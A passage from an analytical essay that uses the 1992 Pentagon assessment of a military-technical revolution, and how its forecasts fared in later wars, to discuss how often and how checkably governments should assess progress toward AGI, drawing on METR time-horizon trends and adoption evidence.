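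In March 2009 ONA sponsored a workshop on how much progress the American military had made, and by Watts's account it largely floundered on that question. Some participants pointed to the rising share of guided weapons. One argued that American forces had already reached the equivalent of the early 1960s. Marshall replied that they were using the wrong measure. The Iraqi army and the Taliban had no comparable weapons, and against them guided bombs had mostly made traditional methods more efficient. He wanted to know how American forces would fight an enemy with plenty of guided weapons and good targeting networks of its own. Nobody could tell, because American forces had never had to fight such an enemy.

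Marshall's measure fits Krepinevich's four-part definition better because it covers more than the weapons, but it is very hard to apply. If only a war against a strong enemy can show how far the change has gone, nobody can disprove "not at 1930" in peacetime. Marshall would have needed a substitute for war, such as regular exercises in which the opposing force also had guided weapons.

Watts sided with Marshall on the main point. The American monopoly he had reported in 2011 still held in 2013, when he tried to explain why the new methods had spread so slowly. Part of the reason, he argued, was that although the individual weapons worked, connecting them to sensors that could find a moving target in time was extremely difficult. In 1991 aircrews had almost no success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, even when a launcher had just revealed its position by firing. Mahnken (2011), in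 *Weapons*, put more weight on the spread of precision weapons and countermeasures to other countries and armed groups, which he expected to erode an American advantage that had lasted twenty years. On either account, one or two decades was about right for the switch to guided bombs but too short for the whole change.

In *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, Watts (2007) attributes the earlier delay mainly to the beliefs of a fighter community that prized a pilot's skill at dive-bombing, rather than to technology. He reports that American forces dropped more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia from February 1972 to February 1973, and that nearly half were direct hits. Yet the Air Force did not fully accept guided weapons as the core of its strike operations until after the 1991 war. The reluctance was partly because the bombs needed clear weather.

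Other parts of the military adopted guided weapons at very different times. American submariners turned to guided torpedoes in the 1940s because an unguided torpedo had little chance of hitting a submerged boat that could change course or depth. Tank crews still relied mainly on unguided shells in 2007 because those shells hit their targets at normal ranges. So a profession may adopt a new tool quickly when its old method plainly fails, but take twenty years when the old method is good enough. If AI follows this pattern, a single adoption date will be misleading, and an assessor should make a separate estimate for each profession that matters.

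### What a time horizon measures

The AI measure that assessors are most likely to use in the same way is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it:

1. METR collects more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
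2. It pays skilled people to do most of them and uses their average time as the length of the task. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
3. It runs the model six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not the time the model works alone, since models usually finish much faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, so its chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

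The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so a doubling time can summarize the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023, and METR's full series since 2019 gives about 196 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, puts the horizon's doubling time at roughly four months.

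Part of the apparent speed depends on METR's choice of tasks. METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days with its older task set and 131 days with the new one. The new set raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

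METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added the warning on May 8, 2026, when it listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it measured at 16 hours or more. By August its public list had no newer model, although the labs had released several. An assessor who wants to know how fast the newest systems are improving therefore has a well-documented trend that doesn't include them.

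### The 1992 timetable at AI speed

Krepinevich's assessment took 349 days, from the meeting of August 1, 1991, to the memo of July 15, 1992. If the time horizon doubled every 89 days, it would double 3.9 times in that period, growing about 15-fold. The table also shows growth for the slower trends and for the two or three years that Marshall was willing to wait before focusing on innovation.

| Doubling time | During the 349-day assessment | During a two-year wait | During a three-year wait |
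|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15-fold | 290-fold | 5,000-fold |
| Four months | 7-fold | 64-fold | 510-fold |
| 196 days | 3.4-fold | 13-fold | 48-fold |

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, when the study begins. By the time the minister receives the study, the horizon would be about six working weeks on the fastest trend, three weeks on the four-month trend and a week and a half on the slowest. Starting from 16 hours, even the slowest trend would bring the horizon to five weeks if the minister waited two years, and to more than four months if the minister waited three.

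This only extrapolates a trend, and the larger numbers shouldn't be taken literally. At 89 days per doubling, 16 hours would become about 80,000 hours in three years, or forty years of one person's work. Nobody could time people on enough tasks of that length to check. The recent trend may also be partly due to labs' rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward. Once that spending makes up most of the budget, it can't keep growing much faster than the budget as a whole.

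But the smaller numbers are close to what has already happened. On METR's January figures, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three and a half hours when OpenAI released it in August 2025. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. The horizon therefore grew at least 4.5-fold in about seven months, somewhat faster than doubling every four months. An office that began a year-long study of what GPT-5 could do would have had to rewrite it before finishing.

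### The case that adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject inferring AI's effects directly from its capabilities. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organizations to adopt the products. They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades because adoption depends on how quickly human habits and institutions change. As one example, they cite factories, which gained little from electricity for almost forty years after the first central power station because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work as well as replace the steam engine. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, which includes much military work.

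This is close to Krepinevich's view that equipment achieves little without new concepts and organizations. METR's caveats also support it. Its tasks have clear instructions and measures of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, not an employee who already knows the project. Models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR grades their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

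Adoption has indeed been slower than the growth in capability:

- **Use by firms.** The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (August 2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reported on how many American firms use AI. On the same Census question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. With a four-month doubling time, the time horizon would have quadrupled.
- **Effect on earnings.** McKinsey (August 2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that saw any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.
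- **Output of programmers.** According to MIT Sloan (September 2026), in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

The finding about programmers may be the most informative, because models are strongest at software. If so much extra code leads to so few extra releases, something other than writing code must be limiting releases.

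But these figures are averages, and someone assessing security may care more about the fastest users. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service can use a new model without redesigning a factory or waiting for a procurement office. The labs also adopt their own models immediately, and if AI speeds up AI research, slow adoption elsewhere will not slow the models' progress. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for the economy as a whole and for large bureaucracies, including most armed forces, but much weaker for a small, capable attacker.

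Forecasts of AGI differ even more than measurements of its progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a panel of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, when most of the expert panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The institute used a very demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to be better than a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

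The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster change. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If the horizon stood at 16 hours in March 2026 and kept doubling at that rate, it would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in the second half of 2028.

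Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions. A model that completes half of a set of year-long software tasks might still be worse than a good nurse manager, judge or diplomat at most of their work, so AI Futures' trend and the panels' date could both be right. The rest comes from disagreement about whether skill at software will carry over to everything else, which can't be settled with METR's data.

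### How often to assess

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, ONA's yearly schedule would suit AGI well, and an office could later switch to a study every two years. The office should spend most of its effort finding out how organizations use AI, because that would determine how fast the change moves.

If AI Futures is right, the office should report at least once per doubling, so that the minister never relies on a figure that is off by more than a factor of two. It would report every three months if the fastest trend in the table holds, every four for the middle one, and every six and a half for the slowest. All three intervals are much shorter than the 1992 cycle, so choosing between the doubling times matters less than deciding whether to track capability or adoption. A monthly report would add little, because METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and often publishes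 much later.

An office that works too slowly in a fast-moving period will describe models that labs have already replaced. Worse, policymakers could keep assuming they have time after that has stopped being true. Marshall could safely be wrong about the pace because a slower revolution only gave the Pentagon more time. If AGI comes faster than the office expected, the government will have lost time it could have used to test defenses or train staff.

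Working too fast also causes problems. METR's new tasks raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, about as much as two and a half months of progress at a four-month doubling time, so an office that reports every quarter could easily mistake a change in the test for a gain in capability. If its warnings repeatedly proved wrong, ministers would learn to ignore the next one. An office of a dozen people that spends every quarter on the latest models would also have little time for history, or for the careful reading of foreign sources that gave ONA its best evidence. A government that acts on each report may buy systems that are out of date when they arrive.

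Missing a fast change is probably a worse error than overreacting to a slow one, because a slow change leaves time to correct the mistake. This supports frequent measurement more than frequent action. One or two people could update the capability figures every quarter while the rest of the office worked on a yearly study of adoption. Any advice to wait should come with a limit, such as two further doublings of the time horizon or six months, whichever comes first. Marshall attached conditions to his own two or three years, but they concerned budgets and troop reductions, and he could not have used either to tell whether the technology had sped up.

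## Checking the 1992 forecasts against later wars

In his 2002 foreword, Marshall wrote that the 1992 assessment had "held up well over time". He did not check the forecasts one by one, and doing so gives a more mixed result. Krepinevich was mostly right about which weapons would become more important. He was not as accurate about which would become less important, and he was mostly wrong to think that strikes from a distance could decide a war quickly.

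The table lists ten of his claims. He gave no probabilities for them and very few dates. Where he gave no date, the table uses 2002 to 2012, his range for the whole change. Most of his forecasts contain a "may", "could" or "likely", so the verdicts depend partly on how firmly one thinks he meant them.

| Claim | Date implied | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| War becomes a contest of "hiders" and "finders" | 2002–2012 | Serbian and Iraqi forces hid from American aircraft; in Ukraine both sides hunt vehicles with drones | True, but late and largely through cheap drones |
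| Tanks move to a supporting role | 2002–2012 | Armor took part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and stayed useful against insurgents; drones now threaten it in Ukraine | Wrong by 2012, undecided since |
| Unmanned aircraft and long-range missiles reduce the need for manned aircraft | 2002–2012 | Drones spread widely; in 2011 the Pentagon still planned to buy 2,443 manned F-35s | Right about the rise, wrong about the decline |
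| Large warships lose importance | 2002–2012 | Missiles hit warships in 2006 and 2022; American carriers kept their role | Wrong by 2012, untested against China |
| Large satellites become a liability | After about 2002 | China shot down one of its own in 2007; Ukraine relied on a network of small ones | Partly true, mainly for commercial reasons |
| Near-simultaneous strikes on an enemy's center of gravity decide wars | 2002–2012 | Kosovo took 78 days; Iraq took a ground invasion | Wrong, with Kosovo as a partial exception |
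| Information dominance decides wars | 2002–2012 | American forces had it over Iraq's army but not over the insurgents | Half right |
| Simulation makes forces learn much faster | None | A 2002 war game gave a useful warning about Iran | Too vague to score |
| Command becomes flatter | 2002–2012 | American strikes stayed under tight control; small drone units find and hit targets in Ukraine | Mostly wrong by 2012, partly right since |
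| A "Streetfighter State" answers with ambiguity, insurgency and human shields | 2002–2012 | Insurgents in Iraq used some of these methods after their state had collapsed | Right about several methods, wrong about who would use them |

### Hiders, finders and tanks

Krepinevich expected better sensors to find more targets and long-range precision weapons to destroy them anywhere in an enemy's territory. Forces would then survive by being small, mobile, stealthy or deceptive. Watts credits this idea of a contest between hiders and finders to a 1996 paper by the analyst Michael Vickers, but the 1992 text already uses those words.

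For two decades, the Americans did most of the long-range finding of targets, while hiding was left mostly to their enemies. Serbian forces in Kosovo used decoys and concealment against NATO aircraft in 1999. By 2011, according to Watts, American adversaries were camouflaging, moving, hardening or burying anything they thought the Americans might strike, and even terrorists could do much of this. Hiding often worked because most American guided weapons needed a precisely located aim point.

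Forces have been more successful at finding targets in Ukraine. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* describes small drones that locate tanks and infantry vehicles and pass their positions to artillery and attack drones. Some drop grenades into a tank's hatch. Together, these weapons find and strike targets as a reconnaissance-strike complex would, but with equipment much cheaper than an airborne radar and a ballistic missile. Krepinevich expected unmanned aircraft to matter, but he thought most states would find a full system too expensive and too hard to integrate.

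The expensive systems have not disappeared, though. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, calls access to American satellite surveillance and the Starlink communications network a decisive advantage for Ukraine. Ukraine combined cheap drones with a costly network that others had built.

The forecast about tanks followed from the forecast about finding the enemy. If long-range weapons could destroy an enemy from a distance, ground forces would have less reason to fight at close range, and tanks would mostly screen the units firing those weapons. Krepinevich allowed for exceptions. Israel could not give up ground on the Golan Heights to gain distance, and weaker armies would try to stay so close to American troops that long-range weapons would be of little use.

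In Iraq the exceptions mattered more than the rule. The United States invaded with armored forces in 2003, and insurgents then fought them at close range in cities, where heavy armor protected the crews. A Marine Corps experiment in the 1990s had already suggested that long-range fire might not be enough. In the exercise, which Watts describes, teams of six to eight marines, with about a hundred troops ashore at a time, directed long-range fire at a mechanized force of nearly 4,000. That force lost 300 vehicles but still took its objectives, a port and an airfield.

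### Aircraft, ships and satellites

The 1992 assessment predicted that unmanned aircraft, cruise missiles and stealth bombers based in the United States would be the "tip of the spear", disabling an enemy's defenses so that older forces could follow. Some of this happened for the reason Krepinevich gave. B-2 stealth bombers flew from Missouri to bomb Serbia in 1999, and the Air Force came to rely heavily on drones over Iraq and Afghanistan.

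But drones did not replace piloted aircraft, and the Pentagon modernized its manned fleet instead of making it less important. Watts reports that stealth aircraft made up only 5.5% of American combat aircraft in 2011. The Pentagon planned to raise the share to about 70% by 2035 by buying F-35s, which carry a pilot. The low share in 2011 also means that stealth, a main feature of Krepinevich's "sunrise systems", had spread slowly in the quarter century since the first stealth fighter entered service.

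The argument about ships was that large ones are easy to find and therefore easy to hit. Smaller forces have since had some success against ships. In 2006 Hezbollah damaged an Israeli corvette ten nautical miles off Beirut with a cruise missile, and in April 2022 Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* with missiles fired from the shore. The more important case is the American aircraft carrier. Watts gives China's anti-ship ballistic missile a range of about 810 nautical miles, while the Navy's main strike fighter could fly out only 390 to 450 nautical miles and return without refueling. A carrier close enough to use its aircraft would be well within the missile's range.

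Watts still called the end of the carrier era only "conceivable", because the missile had not finished testing and the ships had defenses. The US Navy has kept carriers at the center of its fleet, and China has never fired at one. Krepinevich was wrong about the period he had in mind, but he may turn out to be right in a war over Taiwan.

Krepinevich placed the decline of large satellites later than the rest, from the middle of his forecast period onward. He expected enemies to learn to attack them because they were valuable and nearly defenseless, and their owners to turn to larger numbers of smaller satellites that they could replace quickly. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites about 535 miles up, leaving more than 35,000 fragments larger than a centimeter. Starlink closely resembles the remedy he described, but a private company built it to sell internet access,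 which was not a reason he gave.

### Striking at the center of gravity

Krepinevich's boldest forecast was that wars would be won by striking the enemy's center of gravity with long-range weapons almost as soon as war began, without first defeating its army. He defined a center of gravity as the set of targets whose loss would leave a state unable or unwilling to stop an opponent from reaching its goals. In peacetime, analysts would use intelligence and simulation to work out how an enemy's government, power grid and communications functioned, and how much damage would stop each one. Commanders might begin with a "test strike" on a few targets to see whether the effects matched the simulation.

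He wanted to avoid the trial and error of earlier bombing. In the Second World War and over North Vietnam, American air forces had tried one type of target after another, looking for one that mattered enough.

One of the best early criticisms came from FitzSimonds, a naval intelligence officer on Marshall's staff at ONA. In *The Coming Military Revolution* (1995), he pointed out that the idea went back to the First World War and that nobody had ever made it work in wartime. He noted that estimates of how many critical targets a single country had could differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody could find out which was right without fighting that country. He also thought that an enemy's will might depend more on the values of an unfamiliar culture than on power stations.

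Later wars mostly supported him:

- **Kosovo, 1999.** NATO widened its target list over 78 days. Serbia gave in while its army was still largely intact, as Krepinevich's theory allows, but the bombing was gradual and sequential.
- **Iraq, 2003.** The regime fell in about four weeks, but the United States had brought some 175,000 troops to the region, and ground forces took Baghdad.
- **Iran, 2026.** Semafor reported in March that the United States was succeeding at targeted killings and precision strikes. American and allied forces were nevertheless still having to shoot down drones.

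Information dominance was supposed to make such strikes possible. Krepinevich defined it as understanding an adversary's military, political, social and economic structures better than he understands yours. In 2003 the Americans clearly had the military part of this advantage over the Iraqi army. Their air headquarters alone used 58 satellite terminals, by Watts's count, and data traffic in and out of the region peaked at around three billion bits per second.

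But the definition also covers politics and society, and the insurgency showed how little the Americans understood about either. They also did not always keep their own information secret. In 2009 Iranian-backed militants in Iraq were recording video from American drones with software that cost as little as $25.95.

### Simulation and command

Krepinevich thought simulation would let forces test weapons, concepts and organizations on computers, discard the weak ones and reserve expensive field exercises for the rest. He also warned that people could rig a simulation to get the answer they wanted.

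Both the promise and the warning apply to Millennium Challenge, an American war game held in 2002. A team under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played an enemy with the forces that planners expected Iran to have in 2007. In the game, the team launched a surprise attack and sank sixteen American ships in the Persian Gulf. Watts cites a press report in which Van Riper complained that the game "was almost entirely scripted".

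The game had produced a useful warning more than twenty years before the United States went to war with Iran. In 2026 Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, told Semafor that planners had not thought through what would happen if Iran used everything it had. Simulation had given the Pentagon a chance to learn, but it is hard to say what this means for the forecast, because Krepinevich did not say how to measure how much faster a force should learn with simulation.

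He expected junior officers to get direct access to information that headquarters used to ration, and to act quickly on their own within a plan set from above. The change resembled the way companies had cut layers of management. FitzSimonds expected an even bigger change, in which automated decisions would replace much human deliberation because people would be too slow.

Better communications partly centralized control in Iraq and Afghanistan, since commanders could direct strikes from thousands of miles away and crews in Nevada flew many of the drones. Watts thinks the services did not field weapons that choose their own targets partly because their culture favored tight control over strikes. Small Ukrainian drone units are closer to what Krepinevich had in mind. Krepinevich also predicted that hierarchical societies would adapt badly. Russia started slowly with drones, but according to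 Responsible Statecraft it then built effective drone forces, so hierarchy seems to have delayed adaptation more than prevented it.

### The Streetfighter State

Krepinevich thought the most formidable threat of the next ten to twenty years would arguably be a poorer state that was willing to suffer far more damage than the United States. It would combine older technology, possibly including nuclear weapons, with unconventional methods. He called it a Streetfighter State and described what it might do as a conflict grew:

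1. It uses terrorism, subversion and insurgency, all ambiguous enough to stay below the level that would trigger an American response.
2. It appeals to world opinion and draws out negotiations in international bodies, to keep a coalition from forming.
3. If the United States attacks anyway, it tries to deny the Americans the use of space, air and sea without controlling them itself, for example by setting off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to damage electronics.
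4. It places hostages at important targets and military units in cities or beside chemical plants and reactors. It may blow up some of these sites itself and blame the Americans.
5. If American troops occupy the country, it wages an insurgency, partly from sanctuaries in remote areas or neighboring states.

The fifth step resembles what happened in Iraq after 2003, including the attempt to wear down the occupiers with time and casualties. But Krepinevich imagined a regime directing the campaign with the full support of its people. In Iraq the regime had fallen, and an officer who had read the 1992 text would have expected the methods but not the enemy, a mixture of Sunni and Shia insurgents, al Qaeda and foreign fighters with different aims.

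Iran's conduct in 2026 fits the third step, except for the nuclear explosion, because Iran tried to make American operations costly rather than win control of the air. It does not fit the first step, because this was an open war. It is also an awkward test because Krepinevich had named Iran's conduct since the late 1970s as one of his models, so his prediction about a future opponent partly described what Iran was already doing.

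In an unusually firm related forecast, Krepinevich wrote that the equivalent of Iraq ten years later would "almost certainly" be more formidable than Iraq had been in 1990, and would probably have nuclear weapons. In 2003 the opponent was Iraq itself, which had no nuclear weapons and lost faster than almost anyone had expected in 1991. We can clearly judge this forecast wrong only because he gave a date and wrote "almost certainly". He described the Streetfighter State as "probably a worst-case scenario", which made it useful for planning but nearly impossible to refute, because the absence of its worst features hardly counts against him.

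### Cheap drones and the wrong cause

Several forecasts came true for the reason Krepinevich gave. Guided weapons largely replaced unguided ones because they destroyed more per bomb, and rivals looked for countermeasures because they had watched the Gulf War. Other forecasts came true in a different way than he expected. Cheap drones found many of the targets he had expected costly networks to find, and a commercial company launched the small satellites he had forecast.

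This difference matters because governments buy weapons based on what they think the cause is. An official who expected expensive networks to expose everything would protect the American lead in sensors and systems integration, while one who expected cheap drones to do it would build factories. Semafor reports that the Pentagon's main drone production program has a budget of about $1 billion, roughly 6% of what Ukraine allocated to drone production the year before. Jim Baker, who directed ONA after Marshall, complained to Semafor that after four years of effort and a great deal of money, the United States makes about as many artillery shells in a month as Ukraine fires in a week.

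In 1995, FitzSimonds worried that hiding might always cost an enemy less than finding him cost the Americans. He wanted precision weapons to become cheap, but not so cheap that everybody could have them. They did become that cheap. In the Gulf in 2026, American and allied forces fired million-dollar missiles at $20,000 drones, so the cost disadvantage he had feared for the attacker fell on the defender.

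The ratio alone exaggerates the problem. Iran appears to have damaged two radar installations worth half a billion dollars each, and a million-dollar missile that saves one is worth its price. The problem becomes serious when the missiles run out. FitzSimonds had warned that a force could use up its best weapons on one opponent and have too few for the next, and Semafor reports that the United States has been moving scarce weapons out of Asia to keep up. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, says that stocks will recover faster than anyone imagined.

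### Biddle's case against the technology

Biddle (2004) gives a general reason to distrust forecasts that start from weapons. He argues in *Military Power* that neither better technology nor larger numbers can explain victory without considering force employment, the doctrine and tactics an army uses. In his account, success in land warfare since 1917–18 has depended mostly on what he calls the modern system, which includes cover, concealment, dispersion, suppressing fire and independent maneuver by small units. More lethal weapons do far more damage to troops in the open than to troops who use these methods well, so they widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but have much less effect on fights between skilled armies.

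The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history statistically, contrasts this with theories in which the side with better equipment has the advantage. Many combat models are based on such theories. They calculate each side's losses from the other side's numbers and firepower, and mostly leave out skill.

Biddle allows exceptions. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006), a blog post by an admirer of the book, notes that he thought the Coalition's technology would probably have won in 1991 however the two sides had fought. But he thinks people regularly expect too much of new weapons. Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* lists six of his examples: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the airplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb.

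Ukraine is a harder test for Biddle than Iraq was, because both armies have drones and guided weapons. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, Biddle (2023) concludes that the war offers a weaker case for transformation than many people assume, although armies must keep adapting. SIWPS, his research institute at Columbia University, explains that both sides have changed their methods in ways that greatly reduce the effect of the new equipment, so the results look more like those of the world wars.

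In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, published in April 2026, Andriy Zagorodnyuk argues instead that Ukraine is driving a change in doctrine. Rebecca Lissner and John Warden take a position in between, in an article discussed in UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Learning the Right Lessons for the Conflicts of the Future*. They think the war mixes old and new rather than breaking completely with the past.

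Supporters of the revolution thesis have several replies. Watts objects that Biddle limits his claim to conventional war and so doesn't have to explain nuclear weapons. Work told Semafor that good reconnaissance combined with guided weapons was exactly the future he and his colleagues had worried about, and that the United States was not ready for it. But his main evidence from the Gulf partly supports Biddle. Work was alarmed that nobody had put air defenses around the damaged radars, which is a failure of force employment.

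Krepinevich never claimed that technology was enough either, so he and Biddle agree that methods matter. They disagree about whether the new weapons require new methods or only better use of the methods armies worked out in 1918.

Biddle's answer has held up better so far at the front in Ukraine, where troops survive largely by digging in, hiding and spreading out. Krepinevich's has held up better far behind the front, where targets such as oil refineries can't disperse or take cover. Ukraine has repeatedly hit refineries, air bases and arms factories deep inside Russia. Those strikes have not decided the war, though, so they support his forecast of what weapons could reach more than his forecast of what such strikes would achieve.

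Biddle's theory is also hard to score, because force employment can explain any result if an analyst judges how skilled two armies were after learning which one won. A fair test would require someone to grade both armies' skill before the fighting starts.

### Scoring two of the claims

Krepinevich wrote that tanks would "likely become progressively less central to military operations". Readers could fairly score this forecast in three ways. One could call it a miss because tanks were central to the invasion of Iraq. Another could call it a hit because he allowed several decades for the whole transition and drones have since destroyed many tanks in Ukraine. A third could say that Iraq was never a test, because he had listed fighting in cities as an exception.

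He could have written the claim so that they had to agree:

- By December 31, 2012, the US Army will have less than half as many tanks per thousand active soldiers as in 1992, according to its own records. Probability: 60%.
- In the first war after 2000 in which American ground forces fight another state's army, weapons fired from out of sight of their targets will destroy more enemy armored vehicles than tanks and other direct-fire weapons do, according to the official survey of the war. Probability: 70%.

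The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody knows what numbers he would have chosen. Counting tanks per soldier removes the effect of the general cuts after the Cold War. The other forecast tests his explanation, because that could be right even if the Army kept its tanks out of habit.

His claim about the center of gravity causes similar trouble. He wrote that future conflicts "could witness" forces striking at an enemy's jugular from the start. Taken literally, this can't be wrong. A generous reader would count Kosovo as a hit because Serbia yielded without a defeat on the ground. A stricter one would count it as a miss because 78 days of bombing is not a single simultaneous blow. A version they could both score might read:

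- Before the end of 2012, a state will carry out at least 500 air or missile strikes on another state and get it to accept its main public demand within 14 days of the first strike, with no more than 1,000 of its own ground troops in the enemy's territory. Probability: 30%.

Kosovo and Iraq would both fail this test. A critic might find 14 days too strict, but he could have said so in 1992.

When a forecast leaves out the probability, its score can depend heavily on the number a reader supplies. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one reader takes "likely" to mean 55% and another takes it to mean 90%. If the event doesn't happen, the first reader gives the forecaster a score of 0.30 and the second gives him 0.81. If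 it does happen, the scores are 0.20 and 0.01.

Most of the ten claims in the table depend on the same assumption, that sensors and precision weapons would keep improving and that forces would connect them, so they are not ten separate tests. Anyone who extended the trends of 1992 would have got several of the claims right, so Krepinevich deserves more credit for forecasts that went beyond those trends, such as the Streetfighter State's use of insurgent methods.

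Some of his successors were more specific. In the mid-1990s Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that by about 2015 American forces could know nearly everything observable in an area 200 nautical miles on a side. In 2011 Watts reported that battlefields in Iraq and Afghanistan were far from transparent. Owens was too optimistic, but people could learn from his mistake because he had given a date and an area. CSBA later restated the naval forecast as "a degree of surface control" out to several hundred miles from a coast. That adds a distance but doesn't specify how much control or by when.

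### What an AGI forecast must state

"AGI will probably transform intelligence analysis within a decade" has every fault of the 1992 forecasts. To make it checkable, a forecaster would have to state:

- **What the system must do.** This means a fixed set of tasks and a pass mark, because the definitions of AGI differ so much. The test must also be able to measure the level in question. METR's current tasks, for example, are too short to settle a forecast about month-long projects.
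- **Under what conditions.** A system that needs constant correction or costs more than the staff it replaces could pass the same test and change very little.
- **The date and the probability.** "Within a decade" needs a last day, and "probably" needs a number.
- **The cause, as a separate forecast.** AI might take over a job because one lab builds a very capable and expensive model, or because thousands of people run cheap ones. A government would prepare differently for each, as it would have for costly networks and cheap drones.
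- **What would not count.** Exceptions should be on the list from the start, so that nobody can add them after a miss.
- **Who decides, and from which records.** The judge should not be the forecaster or the company that built the system.
- **What the current trend already implies.** Otherwise a forecaster can take credit for extending a line.

A checkable version of the forecast about intelligence analysis might read: "By December 31, 2029, senior analysts who are not told who wrote each report will prefer an AI system's unedited reports to those of experienced colleagues in at least half of 200 comparisons. An outside auditor will choose the topics, and the system will cost less per report than the colleagues do. The probability of this outcome is 65%."

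That forecast covers only what the system can do. A forecast about its effect needs a separate probability, which could be much lower: "By the same date, the agency's staffing records will show that at least a fifth of the analysts who wrote such reports in 2026 have moved to other work because of AI. Probability: 20%."

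## Applying the four-part definition to AGI

Krepinevich's definition requires new technology, military systems that use it, new operational concepts and new organizations, which together fundamentally change how wars are fought. By that standard, AI had not caused a military-technical revolution by October 2026. The technology is advancing quickly but unevenly, and armed forces have built some of it into their systems. They have mostly not put new operational concepts into practice or changed how they are organized. But the definition fits AGI less well than it fits tanks or guided weapons. An office that relied on it alone could correctly report that no revolution was under way and still overlook serious dangers.

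### Technology and systems

Owen Daniels made an earlier attempt at the same exercise, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. He found that AI was dynamic but often failed outside the conditions it was trained for, that military systems using it were immature, and that AI had hardly changed military operations or organization.

The technology has since improved a great deal. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI also described Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of cyber risk.

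Models do worse on problems that are less clearly defined. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The technology is therefore only partly present under METR's demanding definition of AGI, which includes complex projects that last months. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thinks waiting for AGI is a mistake anyway. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025, he argues that today's uneven, "spiky" breakthroughs matter more to planners than a future "messianic" AGI.

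Military systems are also partial. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced partnerships with frontier labs for national security work (cited in *Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026), but a partnership doesn't put a working system in the field. China's military, the PLA, treats AI as central to "intelligentization", which RAND (2026) describes as one of Xi Jinping's top priorities. Outsiders can see AI in the PLA's unmanned vehicles but, according to NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, they lack the reliable information needed to measure how widely the PLA has adopted it. PLA researchers expect AI-enabled battlefield command to come next, but it is still distant.

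Cyber tools are much further along. A general model needs sensors, communications and weapons around it before it can help fight a battle, but a model that can find and exploit software flaws is already most of a cyber weapon. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. The step from technology to military system took a decade or more for guided weapons, but for cyber tools it may take little more than a company's decision about who gets access.

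### Operational concepts and organization

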